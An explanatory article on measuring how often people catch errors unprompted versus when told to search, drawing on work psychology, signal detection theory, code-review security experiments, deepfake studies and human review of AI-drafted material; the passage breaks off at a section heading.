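# How to Measure Whether People Catch Errors They Were Not Asked to Look For

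## What people can find and what they catch unasked

People who work from written material encounter errors in it, such as a wrong total in a budget or an invented source in a report. A proofreading test measures how many errors people find when told to search. Researchers need a different kind of study to measure how many of the same errors people catch during another task, when nobody has mentioned errors. Participants who learn that the researcher is interested in errors start to search for them.

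Suppose an analyst in a city's transport department has a morning to write a one-page recommendation to the council on a new bus route. She works from a four-page briefing that an AI system drafted. One table lists three yearly costs: 4.2 million for drivers, 3.1 million for vehicles and 2.6 million for depots. The sentence under the table gives the total as 8.9 million, but the correct total is 9.9 million. The analyst copies 8.9 million into her recommendation and sends it at noon.

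She did not catch the error, but she can add three numbers, so she could almost certainly have found it if her manager had handed her the briefing and told her to look for a mistake in the numbers. Her miss is therefore not evidence that she lacks the skill. A good score on a proofreading test would also have been poor evidence that she would use that skill that morning.

Something similar happened in Western Australia, where the state government paid the consultancy Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities. Deloitte disclosed that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. In one appendix, two costs added up to A$659m, but the printed total was A$399m (Stanciuc, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, 2026). Stanciuc does not attribute the wrong total to the AI. Readers could catch the error by adding two numbers,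 but the newspaper Guardian Australia found it only after "internet sleuths" had exposed other errors in the study (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026). By then, any reporter who opened the appendix had a good reason to look for mistakes, so the discovery is little evidence of how often readers without such a reason would have caught this one.

### The terms, in one small study

One analyst given one wrong total either catches it or doesn't, so a researcher who wants to measure how often people catch such errors needs many analysts. Suppose she secretly puts the wrong total in the briefing and gives it to 100 comparable analysts. That total is a *hidden error*, also called an embedded, planted or seeded error. She randomly assigns the analysts to two groups of 50. She asks the *uninstructed group* to write the recommendation, without asking them to look for errors. She asks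 the *instructed group* to find the errors in the same briefing.

Say that 40 of the 50 instructed analysts find the wrong total, and that 15 of the 50 uninstructed analysts challenge it. (These numbers are invented.) *Capacity* is the share of a given set of errors that people find when someone tells them to search and they try their hardest: here, 80%. *Resilience* is the share of the same errors that people challenge in the course of a task when nobody has asked them to check: here, 30%. The *checking gap* is the difference:

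checking gap = capacity − resilience = 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points.

If the briefing contains several hidden errors, each share is the fraction of all analyst-error pairs in which the analyst caught the error. Subtracting one share from the other makes sense only if both groups face the same errors and consist of comparable people. If the instructed group gets simple addition errors and the uninstructed group gets a subtle mistake about depreciation, the difference will mostly reflect how hard the errors are to spot.

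The council depends on resilience, but a manager also needs to know capacity to decide what to fix. If resilience is 30% and capacity is 35%, most analysts cannot find this kind of error, and they need training or better information. If resilience is still 30% but capacity is 80%, most of them already know enough, and another course in arithmetic is unlikely to help much.

The gap is a difference between groups, so it doesn't show which individuals missed an error they would have found if asked. In the invented study, 35 uninstructed analysts let the total pass. If everyone who challenged it unasked would also have found it on request, then about 25 of those 35 would have found it on request too, but there is no way to tell which 25.

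A *spontaneous challenge* is any unprompted act that stops or questions an error. It counts if the analyst writes 9.9 million in her recommendation without comment, asks a colleague where 8.9 million came from, looks the figure up in the department's accounts, rejects the draft, or reports the fault to whoever runs the AI system. The silent correction is the easiest for a researcher to overlook because it leaves no complaint, but it still gets the right number to the council. A doubt that the analyst keeps to herself does not count, and neither does a question she raises only after her manager has asked whether the numbers are right.

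An analyst could score well on resilience by querying everything. She would challenge every hidden error, but she would also delay every recommendation. The briefing therefore also needs *clean items*, which are matched pieces of material with no hidden error, such as a second table of three costs with a correct total. If the analyst queries that total, she makes a *false challenge*. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes tests of whether staff can still check work when an automated checker fails, and it also counts false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. A false challenge can be reasonable, since looking up a correct figure may be worth the time when a council is about to vote on it. The researcher counts false challenges to learn whether a group stops more errors because it tells wrong figures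 from right ones or because it objects more often to everything.

### Looking, noticing, objecting

The analyst has to do three things to catch the wrong total. First, she has to look, which means doing something that could expose the error, such as adding up the column. Reading "8.9 million" to copy it, as she did, is not enough. Second, she has to notice that her sum differs from the printed total and conclude that the mistake is in the briefing, not in her addition. Third, she has to object, by correcting the figure or raising it with someone. If she fails at any step, the same wrong number goes to the council.

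The closest published match to this division is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which followed programmers working with an AI coding agent. The study recorded whether each programmer ran a check relevant to the task, whether the check produced evidence of the defect, whether the programmer recognised the defect, and whether the programmer repaired it. In five of the 35 cases where programmers had produced evidence that exposed a planted defect, they failed to see what it meant. The draft paper *AI Resilient Interfaces* separates the steps more generally, because users cannot undo a choice that an AI system has made for them until they notice it, and even then they may judge it badly.

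Before any of the three steps, people need access to the cues that would reveal an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available to people from whether people detect them. If the briefing had contained the total without the three costs, and the analyst had no access to the accounts, even a careful analyst could not have found the mistake. The problem is worse with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and hand over a finished result. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people cannot reliably catch such systems' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Capacity is low for errors of that kind, so the checking gap may be close to zero even though people catch few of them.

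An instruction to search for errors most directly affects looking. An analyst told to find errors adds up the column because that is now the task. The instruction also affects objecting. Ordinarily, a query takes time, delays the recommendation and may embarrass the colleague who commissioned the briefing, but in the instructed group a query is what the researcher asked for. Noticing should change least, because the instruction doesn't improve the analyst's arithmetic or knowledge of transport economics, although someone who expects a mistake will probably be quicker to suspect the briefing when two numbers don't match. If this is right, the checking gap comes mainly from looking and objecting, while the errors that even the instructed group misses are mostly failures to notice.

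Real incidents rarely show why an error got through. In England, West Midlands Police supported a ban on visiting football fans with intelligence that included a match that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the force blamed faulty web searches for months before its chief constable acknowledged, in January 2026, that the match came from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. This explains where the error came from, but not whether the officers who read the entry never looked the match up, looked and saw nothing odd, or had doubts and kept quiet. A researcher who plants the error and records the work has a better chance of telling these possibilities apart.

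### Other names, and other meanings

"Capacity" and "resilience" are not settled terms for this distinction. Work psychologists use an older pair, "maximum performance" for what people can do and "typical performance" for what they will do. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) lists the three conditions for maximum performance that Paul Sackett and colleagues proposed in 1988: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the work is short enough for them to sustain the effort. The instructed group meets all three.

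Resilience needs its own name because it fits less closely with typical performance, which is how well people ordinarily do the job they have been given, such as how fast a cashier processes goods. The uninstructed analyst's job is to write a recommendation. Checking the total is extra, and she may not consider it her job at all.

Gan and Gan's "verification capacity" is similar to capacity as defined above, but it means the ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated checker. For capacity, the analysts in both groups keep whatever tools the job normally gives them.

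"Resilience" is the more troublesome word. The standards body ISO (2017) uses it for a company's ability to absorb and adapt to an unpredictable world. Woods (2015) sorted its technical uses into four groups, including recovery after a shock, robustness, and the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits. Woods (2018) explains in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that resilience engineering, the field that studies this last ability, treats resilience as a kind of capacity. A reader from that field would find it odd to contrast resilience with capacity.

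Resilience here is a percentage that applies only to one group of people doing one task with one set of errors. It does not measure how well the transport department recovers once the wrong figure has reached the council.

### Review rules and detection tests

Because AI systems are unreliable, many organisations require a person to review their output before anyone uses it. This rule depends on resilience. To show that the rule works, an organisation may ask its reviewers to find the mistakes in a batch of AI drafts, but that test measures capacity. With the invented figures above, the test result is 80%. The organisation would then expect reviewers to miss the error in 20 of every 100 briefings with a wrong total, but in daily use they would miss it in 70.

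Reviewing is part of a reviewer's job, but a standing duty to approve drafts is a much weaker prompt than a request to find the errors in a particular draft. The drafts keep coming, other work is waiting, and nobody has suggested that today's draft contains a mistake. Lawyers should know by now that they must check AI-generated material before filing it, yet Scientific American reports that invented content keeps appearing in court filings. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility. Some reviewers, however, go through each output line by line to find faults. They work under conditions close to those of the instructed group, and capacity may predict their performance well.

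European law has the same ambiguity. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that overseers are "enabled" to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it. Enabling overseers means giving them capacity, but whether the overseer of a hiring system does override a bad output on a busy afternoon is a question of resilience. A provider could satisfy much of the wording without knowing whether that would happen. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to the copy of *Article 14* in the online collection AI Act Documents.

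Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what the machine does not flag, instead of checking independently. The standard review is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) stresses that people may favour the machine even when other information contradicts it. The analyst shows this bias if she accepts 8.9 million from the AI system but would have checked the same figure from a trainee, or if she does not check the total because the software flagged nothing.

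Automation bias is one possible cause of low resilience, and the two are easy to confuse. An analyst who never checks anybody's sums has low resilience but no particular bias towards machines. Her colleague might check less carefully only when the draft comes from an AI system. To tell them apart, a researcher has to show both of them the same wrong total under a human author's name.

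## Why ability and everyday checking come apart

An analyst who never checks anybody's sums may still be very good at arithmetic. A manager might nevertheless choose reviewers by their scores on a proofreading test, hoping that the top scorers also catch the most errors on an ordinary day. Work psychologists have studied the closely related question of how well people's best efforts predict their everyday work.

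### Best efforts and daily work

In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed three conditions for maximum performance, each of which removes a choice that workers ordinarily have. A cashier who knows she is being watched can hardly spend the time on something else. If she accepts an instruction to do her best, she works hard, and if the test is short, she doesn't need to pace herself. Under these conditions, differences in test scores should mostly reflect ability. On an ordinary shift she has these choices again, so her results also depend on motivation.

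*Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010) reports a study that compared supermarket cashiers' scores on a job sample test with four weeks of their daily work. The study covered two samples, of 635 and 735 cashiers, from 12 chains. Speed on the test correlated with daily speed at 0.14 in one sample and 0.32 in the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For accuracy, which is closer to catching errors, the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.17. The measures were highly reliable, so random noise does not easily explain these low correlations.

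Klehe and Anderson compared the two conditions within a single session. They asked 138 students to look up hardware prices in two shops' online catalogues, alone, on a computer with games and open internet access. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came in, watched for five minutes and left. The students entered 0.65 correct prices a minute before the visit, 0.87 during it and 0.70 afterwards. Practice cannot explain the peak, because output fell once the experimenter had gone. The main change was in effort. The students spent 70% of their time on the task before the visit, 82% during it and 59% afterwards. Their search strategies did not improve while they were being watched, and were slightly less efficient than after the experimenter left. This fits the idea that telling people to search changes how much they look more than how well they notice.

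Watched and unwatched performance correlated at 0.65 for the first unwatched period and 0.49 for the second. Both correlations are much higher than the cashiers', as expected when the same people do the same task within two hours. In *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, Beus and Whitman (2012) pooled the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.42, which varied with the complexity of the task, the type of measure and the study setting.

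It is also an average over imperfect comparisons. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes Sackett's later complaint that few studies had compared typical and maximum performance fairly. A fair comparison measures both in the same way, at the same time, and with equal specificity and reliability. Field studies usually fail to meet one of these requirements, and short laboratory studies cannot measure long-term performance. Klehe and Latham tried to make a fairer comparison with 167 business students, whose classmates rated their teamwork on the same scale under both typical and maximum conditions. Ability and motivation both predicted the students' typical performance, but only ability predicted their maximum performance.

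If capacity and resilience also correlated at 0.42, differences in capacity would account for about 18% of the variation in resilience (0.42 squared is 0.18). A manager who took two analysts at random and picked the one with the better proofreading score would have about a 64% chance of picking the one who catches more errors unasked, compared with 50% for a coin toss (assuming that both scores follow a normal distribution). The test is therefore somewhat useful to a manager who has to choose ten reviewers from a hundred applicants and knows nothing else about them, but it is a poor guide to what any one of them will do.

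Even if capacity and resilience were perfectly correlated, a test of capacity could not replace a measure of resilience, because two measures can rank people identically and still differ in level. If every analyst challenged exactly half of the errors she could find on request, capacity would predict the ranking perfectly, but a manager who used the test score as a measure of resilience would overestimate it by a factor of two.

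People's ordinary performance may match their best less closely in checking than in scanning groceries, since they may not see checking as part of their job. Personality is not an obvious way to predict this gap. When Xu observed 48 sushi chefs at their ordinary and their best performance, self-regulation predicted the gap, but conscientiousness and emotional stability did not. With so few chefs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of personality.

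### When a check is worth its cost

Some of the difference between capacity and resilience is sensible economy. A check takes time, and most checks find nothing. As a rough rule, a check pays when

probability of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss if it gets through > cost of the check.

Suppose the analyst could compare the driver costs in her briefing with the department's accounts. This would take ten minutes, or $8 of her time. She expects a figure like this to be wrong 2% of the time. The accounts use different categories, so the comparison would expose an error only 60% of the time. An error that got through would cost $500 to fix. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.) The check would save 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 on average, which is less than the $8 it would cost.

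If she skips every check of this kind, her resilience to such errors is zero, but she has done nothing wrong, so low resilience is not always a fault. Suppose her manager then asks her to find the mistakes in the briefing, and she takes this as a hint that there are some. If she raises her estimate of the chance of an error to 20%, the same ten minutes are worth $60. She is right to check when asked and to skip the check otherwise. A large checking gap can therefore arise among people who all behave reasonably.

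Adding up the three costs listed under the table would have taken about 20 seconds, or 27 cents at the same wage, and would have exposed almost any wrong total. With the same 2% chance of an error, that check was worth nearly $10, so by this rule it was a mistake to copy 8.9 million without adding up the costs.

The value of a check also depends on who pays for the error. If the error costs the council $5,000, and the analyst's department bears only $500 of that, comparing the accounts is worth $60 to the council and $6 to the department. The department can then have good reason to skip the check even though skipping it is bad for the council.

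The error rate is usually the least certain number in the calculation. An analyst who never checks gets little evidence of how often her material is wrong, so her estimate of 2% may go uncorrected for years. Someone who has just started using a new AI system has hardly any basis for an estimate. The 60% chance of finding an error is uncertain too, since people who seldom meet errors may search less well when they do look. A researcher who plants an error in every briefing makes errors far more common than her participants have reason to expect, so she has to use the error rate of their ordinary work to judge whether they should have checked.

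### Three steps, multiplied

The cost rule mostly concerns looking, but an error can also get through when people look and fail to notice it, or notice it and keep quiet. The losses at these steps multiply. Suppose that uninstructed analysts look in the right place for half of the errors, notice 60% of the errors they look at, and object to 80% of those they notice:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Their resilience is 24%. Instructed analysts look everywhere and report every error they find, so they miss only the errors they fail to notice. Their capacity is 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 60%. The checking gap is 36 points, though no single step looks very bad on its own.

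A manager can also use the multiplication to compare remedies. Resilience would double to 48% if everyone looked, but would rise only to 30% if everyone who noticed an error objected. Training that raised noticing from 60% to 80% would lift resilience to 32%, but it would also lift capacity to 80%, widening the checking gap from 36 to 48 points. A manager trying to minimise the gap would count that training as a failure, even though people would be catching more errors.

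The calculation assumes that people in both groups are equally good at noticing the errors they look at. But uninstructed analysts may look mainly where errors are easy to see, and then they would notice more than 60% of the errors they look at. A researcher also cannot work out the three shares from the 24% alone, because analysts who look at 80% of the errors, notice 60% of those and object to half of what they notice also end up at 24%. She needs more than a count of missed errors to narrow down the cause.

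### Fewer looks or a higher threshold

False challenges, in which a reader objects to a correct item, supply some of the missing information. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, offers a way to use them. The theory assumes that every item arouses some level of suspicion in a reader. Wrong items arouse more suspicion than correct ones on average, but the levels overlap because some errors look fine and some correct figures look odd. The reader objects when her suspicion passes a threshold.

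Let H be the share of wrong items that people challenge and F the share of correct items that they challenge. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response threshold: a = z(1 − F)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity is how much more suspicion wrong items arouse, on average, than correct ones. The threshold is how far suspicion must rise above the average for a correct item before the reader objects. Gan and Gan use the same formulas to measure how well reviewers detect errors. The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among wrong items as among correct ones, which a researcher should check if she has enough data.

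Suppose the instructed analysts challenge 60% of the wrong items and 10% of the correct ones. Their sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and their threshold is 1.28. The uninstructed analysts challenge 24% of the wrong items. How many correct ones they challenge depends on whether their sensitivity, their threshold, or both differ from those of the instructed analysts.

Perhaps they examine everything just as well but want stronger evidence before they bother anyone. This could be reasonable, since an analyst who sees a 10% chance of a $500 error does better to keep quiet if a query costs $60 in delay and embarrassment. Their sensitivity would still be 1.53, so for hits to fall to 24% (z = −0.71), their threshold would have to rise to 1.53 + 0.71 = 2.24. Only about 1.3% of correct items would seem suspicious enough to exceed it.

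They may instead check only 40% of the items, treating those exactly as the instructed group would. Hits then fall to 0.4 × 60% = 24%, and false challenges fall to 0.4 × 10% = 4%. If they check every item but hurry, and this lowers their sensitivity without changing their threshold, false challenges remain at 10%.

| Situation | Wrong items challenged | Correct items challenged | d′ calculated from the two rates |
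|---|---|---|---|
| Told to search | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Unasked, with a higher threshold | 24% | 1.3% | 1.5 |
| Unasked, looking at 40% of items | 24% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Unasked, looking at everything hastily | 24% | 10% | 0.6 |

The causes need different remedies. If the threshold is high, the department can make queries easier and less embarrassing to raise. If people aren't looking, it can give them time to check or do some of the checks for them. In the third row, the uninstructed group discriminates as well as ever when they look, but their calculated d′ would be only 1.0 because it mixes the items they examined with the items they didn't. A researcher who missed this might conclude that they had become worse at telling correct items from incorrect ones and send them on a course.

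Counting false challenges is not enough to separate some causes. Analysts who look at half of the items and voice only 80% of their suspicions, regardless of how strong those suspicions are, would also challenge 24% of wrong items and 4% of correct ones. To distinguish this kind of silence from not looking, a researcher has to record what people do, such as whether they open the accounts.

She also needs many clean items, because in a hundred of them, false-alarm rates of 1.3% and 4% amount to about one challenge and four. Gan and Gan consider reviewers who detect half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. With 100 wrong and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, half the difference between the second and third rows of the table. Increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16.

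### Belief as the default

According to the cost rule, an analyst who skips a check has at least a rough idea of the odds. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Levine argues that people usually don't consider the odds at all. They believe what others tell them and don't think to doubt it until something triggers the thought. The trigger may be a possible motive for lying, a shifty manner, a message that contradicts itself, a conflict with something the listener already knows, or a warning from a third party. People go on believing what they have heard unless the trigger is strong enough to make them suspicious, in which case they start to examine it.

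Levine's theory is about lying, and a wrong total in a briefing is not normally a lie, so the theory has to be extended to cover errors. But several of the triggers apply easily. The three costs contradicted the printed total, and a manager's request to find the mistakes is a warning from a third party. On this account, the analyst never considered whether adding up the column was worth 20 seconds.

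Levine first saw people's readiness to believe as lazy thinking, but later came to see it as useful because most people are honest most of the time. With the invented figures, accepting everything also produces more correct judgments when errors are rare. If 2% of items are wrong, someone who accepts everything judges 98% of items correctly. The instructed analysts, who catch 60% of the errors but wrongly challenge 10% of the correct items, judge only about 89% correctly. Accepting everything is still the worse policy if a missed error does far more harm than a needless query.

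The two accounts differ most clearly on how stakes affect checking. People who weigh costs should check more when an error would do more damage, even if nothing looks odd. In the accounts example, doubling the loss from $500 to $1,000 makes the check worth $12, so the analyst should start checking. If Levine is right, the higher stakes should have little effect on her checking unless they also make her suspicious. A researcher could test this by planting the same error in briefings for a minor decision and a major one, without hinting that anything might be wrong. Planting a more glaring contradiction would be less informative, because it should increase checking under either account.

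The theory also matters for how researchers ask questions, because someone who has to rate each statement as true or false is already considering whether it might be false. In Levine's first experiment, even participants he had made highly suspicious leaned towards belief, but they had been prompted to judge. Clare and Levine later tested for unprompted suspicion, which is closer to resilience.

Not everyone accepts that belief is a separate default state. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the theory with the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people reason in a roughly Bayesian way, weighing each piece of information by how informative they think it is, and that they reach "true" and "false" by the same process. The two accounts describe very different mental processes but lead to many of the same predictions about behaviour, so counting challenges may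 not show which account is correct.

Triggers also make false challenges harder to interpret. Suppose something odd prompts people to look at 40% of the wrong items but only 13% of the correct ones, and they then judge those items as the instructed group does. They would challenge 24% of the wrong items and 1.3% of the correct ones, the same rates as if they had looked at everything with a higher threshold. A false-challenge rate of 4% would be evidence against a higher threshold as the only cause, but a rate of 1.3% would be consistent with either explanation, so the researcher would again need a record of where people looked.

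### When better checkers erode skill

Capacity can change too, because people lose skills they don't practise. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much human checking skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. Skill costs money to maintain, and extra skill prevents fewer errors when the checker is good, so an organisation that buys a better checker has reason to keep less skill. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.

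The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, so a low reserve of skill need not be a sign of complacency. The cost rule applies to years of training as it does to ten minutes with the accounts. Detection also depends on how much of the harm from errors the organisation bears. With a checker of medium quality, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50% of errors when the checker first fails, and one that bears 30% of the harm detects 23%.

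These results come from a model with chosen parameters, and nobody has measured such a decline from start to finish. The nearest evidence Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients may account for some of the fall.

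If skill does decline in this way, the checking gap can shrink because people have become worse at finding errors. Suppose the share of errors the analysts can find without the software falls from 60% to 30%, while they still challenge 24% unasked. The gap narrows from 36 points to 6, but they catch no more errors than before, and telling them to search would now help very little.

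## Experiments that change only the instruction

Some of the clearest experiments that keep the flawed material the same and vary only the instruction come from software engineering. In code review, developers read a colleague's proposed change before it goes into the product, so a researcher can plant a flaw in a task that many developers do every day.

### One instruction about security

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review the same 160 lines of code, which handled registration for a web service. The code contained two planted vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

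The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four sets of instructions. One group of 33 read nothing about security. Another group of 41 read that the researchers were interested in security issues, along with a definition of a vulnerability. The other 76 received the same security instruction and a checklist. Some of them got a checklist with 22 items, and the rest got one with seven items tailored to this code.

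Without the security instruction, one of 33 developers (3%) found the password in the log, and seven (21%) objected to MD5. With the instruction alone, 19 of 41 (46%) found the password and 25 (61%) objected to MD5. The gaps are 43 and 40 percentage points. The groups were small, so the margins of error are roughly 16 and 20 points either way, but even the low ends, about 27 and 20 points, are substantial.

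The checklists added little. Developers with either checklist found the password in the log 46% of the time, the same rate as those with the instruction alone. For MD5, the rates were 57% with the long checklist and 68% with the tailored one. Neither differed significantly from the 61% with the instruction alone, although both checklists contained items that pointed to the planted flaws. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

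In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a security instruction made developers about 4.4 times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Counting both flaws together, developers with the instruction alone found 44 and missed 38 (54% found), while those without it found 8 and missed 58 (12% found). Braz and colleagues describe developers with security instructions as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but eight is the ratio of the odds, which are the number found divided by the number missed. The odds were 1.16 with the instruction and 0.14 without it.

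The researchers also asked everyone, including the group that read nothing about security, to take the review as seriously as possible. These developers were examining code for faults, and they were volunteers who had finished the experiment, which only 165 of the 522 people who opened it did. Their rates of 3% and 21% therefore measure how often careful reviewers catch a fault outside their usual focus. People using the code for another task, such as building a feature, might catch fewer.

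The one uninstructed developer who found the password in the log worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about sensitive information in logs, so the bank had in effect already given the security instruction.

After revealing the flaws, the researchers asked the developers why they had missed them. For the password, uninstructed developers most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. For MD5, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience, with ten mentions. Three others said that finding such a flaw was not their responsibility. Explanations after the fact are not always reliable, but lack of knowledge or experience fits the experimental result, since ten out of 33 is 30%, not far from the 39% of developers who missed MD5 even with the security instruction.

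Braz and colleagues did not report how often each group objected to sound code. The security instruction may therefore have increased false objections as well as correct ones.

### Asking the same people again

In an earlier experiment, each developer reviewed the code both before and after a warning. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 developers a program for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the program contained a textbook vulnerability, SQL injection, which lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into an input field. The other 66 received a less familiar flaw with the same root cause. Their version accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative one.

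In the first review, 52 of the 80 developers (65%) found the SQL injection and 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The researchers then asked some questions about security, announced that the code contained a vulnerability without naming its type, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Another 13 developers found the SQL injection, bringing the total to 81%. Only seven more found the unchecked number, bringing that total to 32%. Sixty of the 146 developers never found the flaw in the code they reviewed.

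This design identifies the individuals who missed a flaw and then found it when asked, which a comparison of two groups cannot do. Its weakness is that the warning came with a second chance to read the code. Some of the 20 late discoveries might have happened without any warning, and no group reread the code without one.

The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which gives a rough check on this. In the first review, 70 developers missed it, and nobody who looked again reported it. Rereading alone doesn't seem to have helped much, although people hunting for a security flaw may have noticed the bug and not mentioned it.

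Most of the developers who reported the SQL injection only after the warning said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. Another explanation, given three times, was a lack of confidence. These developers had spotted the flaw the first time but had not been sure it was a problem, and the warning gave them the confidence to object.

An instruction can have just as large an effect on people who write code. Naiakshina and colleagues, as summarised by Braz and colleagues, gave 40 computer science students a programming task that involved storing passwords. Half received a description that did not mention security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The other half were explicitly told to produce a secure solution, and 12 of them achieved some level of security. A later study of freelance developers also found a significant benefit from asking for security. These studies measure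 whether people add a protection themselves, not whether they notice that someone else left it out. Some students may also have reasonably assumed that an exercise that didn't mention security didn't need any.

Even a survey question can have a similar effect. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 developers which issues they focus on in a review, and nine mentioned security. After the researchers brought up security, 111 of the same developers said they always consider it. The experiments suggest that the first answer is closer to what developers do in reviews.

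### When a warning is not enough

Deepfakes are videos that AI has altered or generated to look real. For *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues recruited 1,093 people in the UK to watch five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only authentic videos. Two other groups saw four of those videos and a high-quality deepfake, but only one of these two received a warning.

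Afterwards, the researchers asked both unwarned groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only authentic videos. People reported something odd about as often when there was no fake to notice, so the first figure does not show that a third of viewers sensed the fake.

The warned group knew that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake and had to say which. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and no other video. This score is strict because choosing even one real video counts as a failure. If someone judged each video correctly 74% of the time, and the five judgments were independent, they would get all five right 22% of the time.

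Another 45% of the warned viewers chose more than one video, and some of them must have included the deepfake. The remaining third chose a single authentic video. The share who chose the deepfake at all is therefore between 22% and 67%, but many of these viewers also chose an authentic video. Among viewers who chose just one video, 39% chose the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so people had some ability to recognise it, but not much.

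A checking gap is meaningful only if the researcher scores both groups by the same rule. Here, an unwarned viewer could score by finding anything odd in any video, while a warned viewer had to identify exactly the right one, so subtracting the unwarned 32.9% from the warned 21.6% would give a meaningless negative gap.

Other deepfakes are easier to recognise. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) used real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Participants who were asked whether each video was real or fake correctly identified 72% of the deepfakes with computer-generated voices. They also wrongly judged 14% of the real speeches from the same collection to be fake.

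In a separate experiment, 200 people saw, heard or read ten items from this collection and answered the neutral question "What comes to mind?" They expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the real ones. Their rate of correct identification was 40 percentage points lower than with the direct question. False suspicions were also less common, so the direct question seems to have made people more willing to answer "fake" as well as helping them spot the fakes.

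These two figures come from separate experiments, so other differences in participants or procedures may explain part of the gap. Participants who answered the neutral question also had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters, which is more attention than most clips receive on social media. Still, the question did not mention authenticity, and many people raised the issue themselves. When the researchers showed a crude deepfake in which a man's face and glasses visibly changed, 86.5% of the answers expressed suspicion.

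The 32.4% also depends on how the researchers read the answers. Three of them independently judged whether an answer expressed suspicion, and the majority decided. Two saw suspicion in 11% of all answers and the third in 22%.

### A large gap or a low ceiling

The table below compares how many errors people caught when they were and weren't asked to look for them. The last column shows the errors they missed even when asked. These misses show the limit on how much any reminder can help, which is set by people's ability to find errors.

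| Planted flaw | Source | Found unasked | Found when asked | Gap in points | Missed even when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the log | Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 3% | 46% | 43 | 54% |
| MD5 | Braz and colleagues, 2022 | 21% | 61% | 40 | 39% |
| SQL injection | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 65% | 81% | 16 | 19% |
| Unchecked number | Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 21% | 32% | 11 | 68% |
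| Deepfake speech with computer-generated voice | Groh and colleagues | 32% | 72% | 40 | 28% |

Without a security instruction, developers found MD5 and the unchecked number equally often (seven out of 33 and 14 out of 66, both 21%). Testing only uninstructed developers would therefore have shown no difference between the two problems. A security instruction raised detection of MD5 to 61%, but only 32% of developers ever found the unchecked number, even after learning that the code contained a vulnerability. A reminder to think about security could prevent many of the MD5 misses, but most developers would need training or a tool that tests the inputs to catch the unchecked number.

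The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments used different code and different instructions. If anything, the difference in instructions makes the contrast stronger. The developers who missed the unchecked number had a second look and knew there was something to find, whereas those reviewing the MD5 code knew only that the researchers were interested in security.

Testing only an instructed group would also be misleading. Developers who were asked to look found the SQL injection less than twice as often as the password in the log (81% against 46%), but those who weren't asked found it more than 20 times as often (65% against 3%). A manager who compared these risks using only the instructed results would badly underestimate the gap in detection rates in a general review, where the leaked password is usually missed.

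A low ceiling on detection limits what an organisation can expect from human review. Asking people to look more closely for deepfakes like the one of Tom Cruise would help them catch some more fakes, but it would also lead them to reject many authentic videos. Lewis and colleagues conclude that warnings may have to rely on people's trust in an outside source that has checked the video, because most people cannot confirm the warning by watching it.

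### Suspicion before anyone asks

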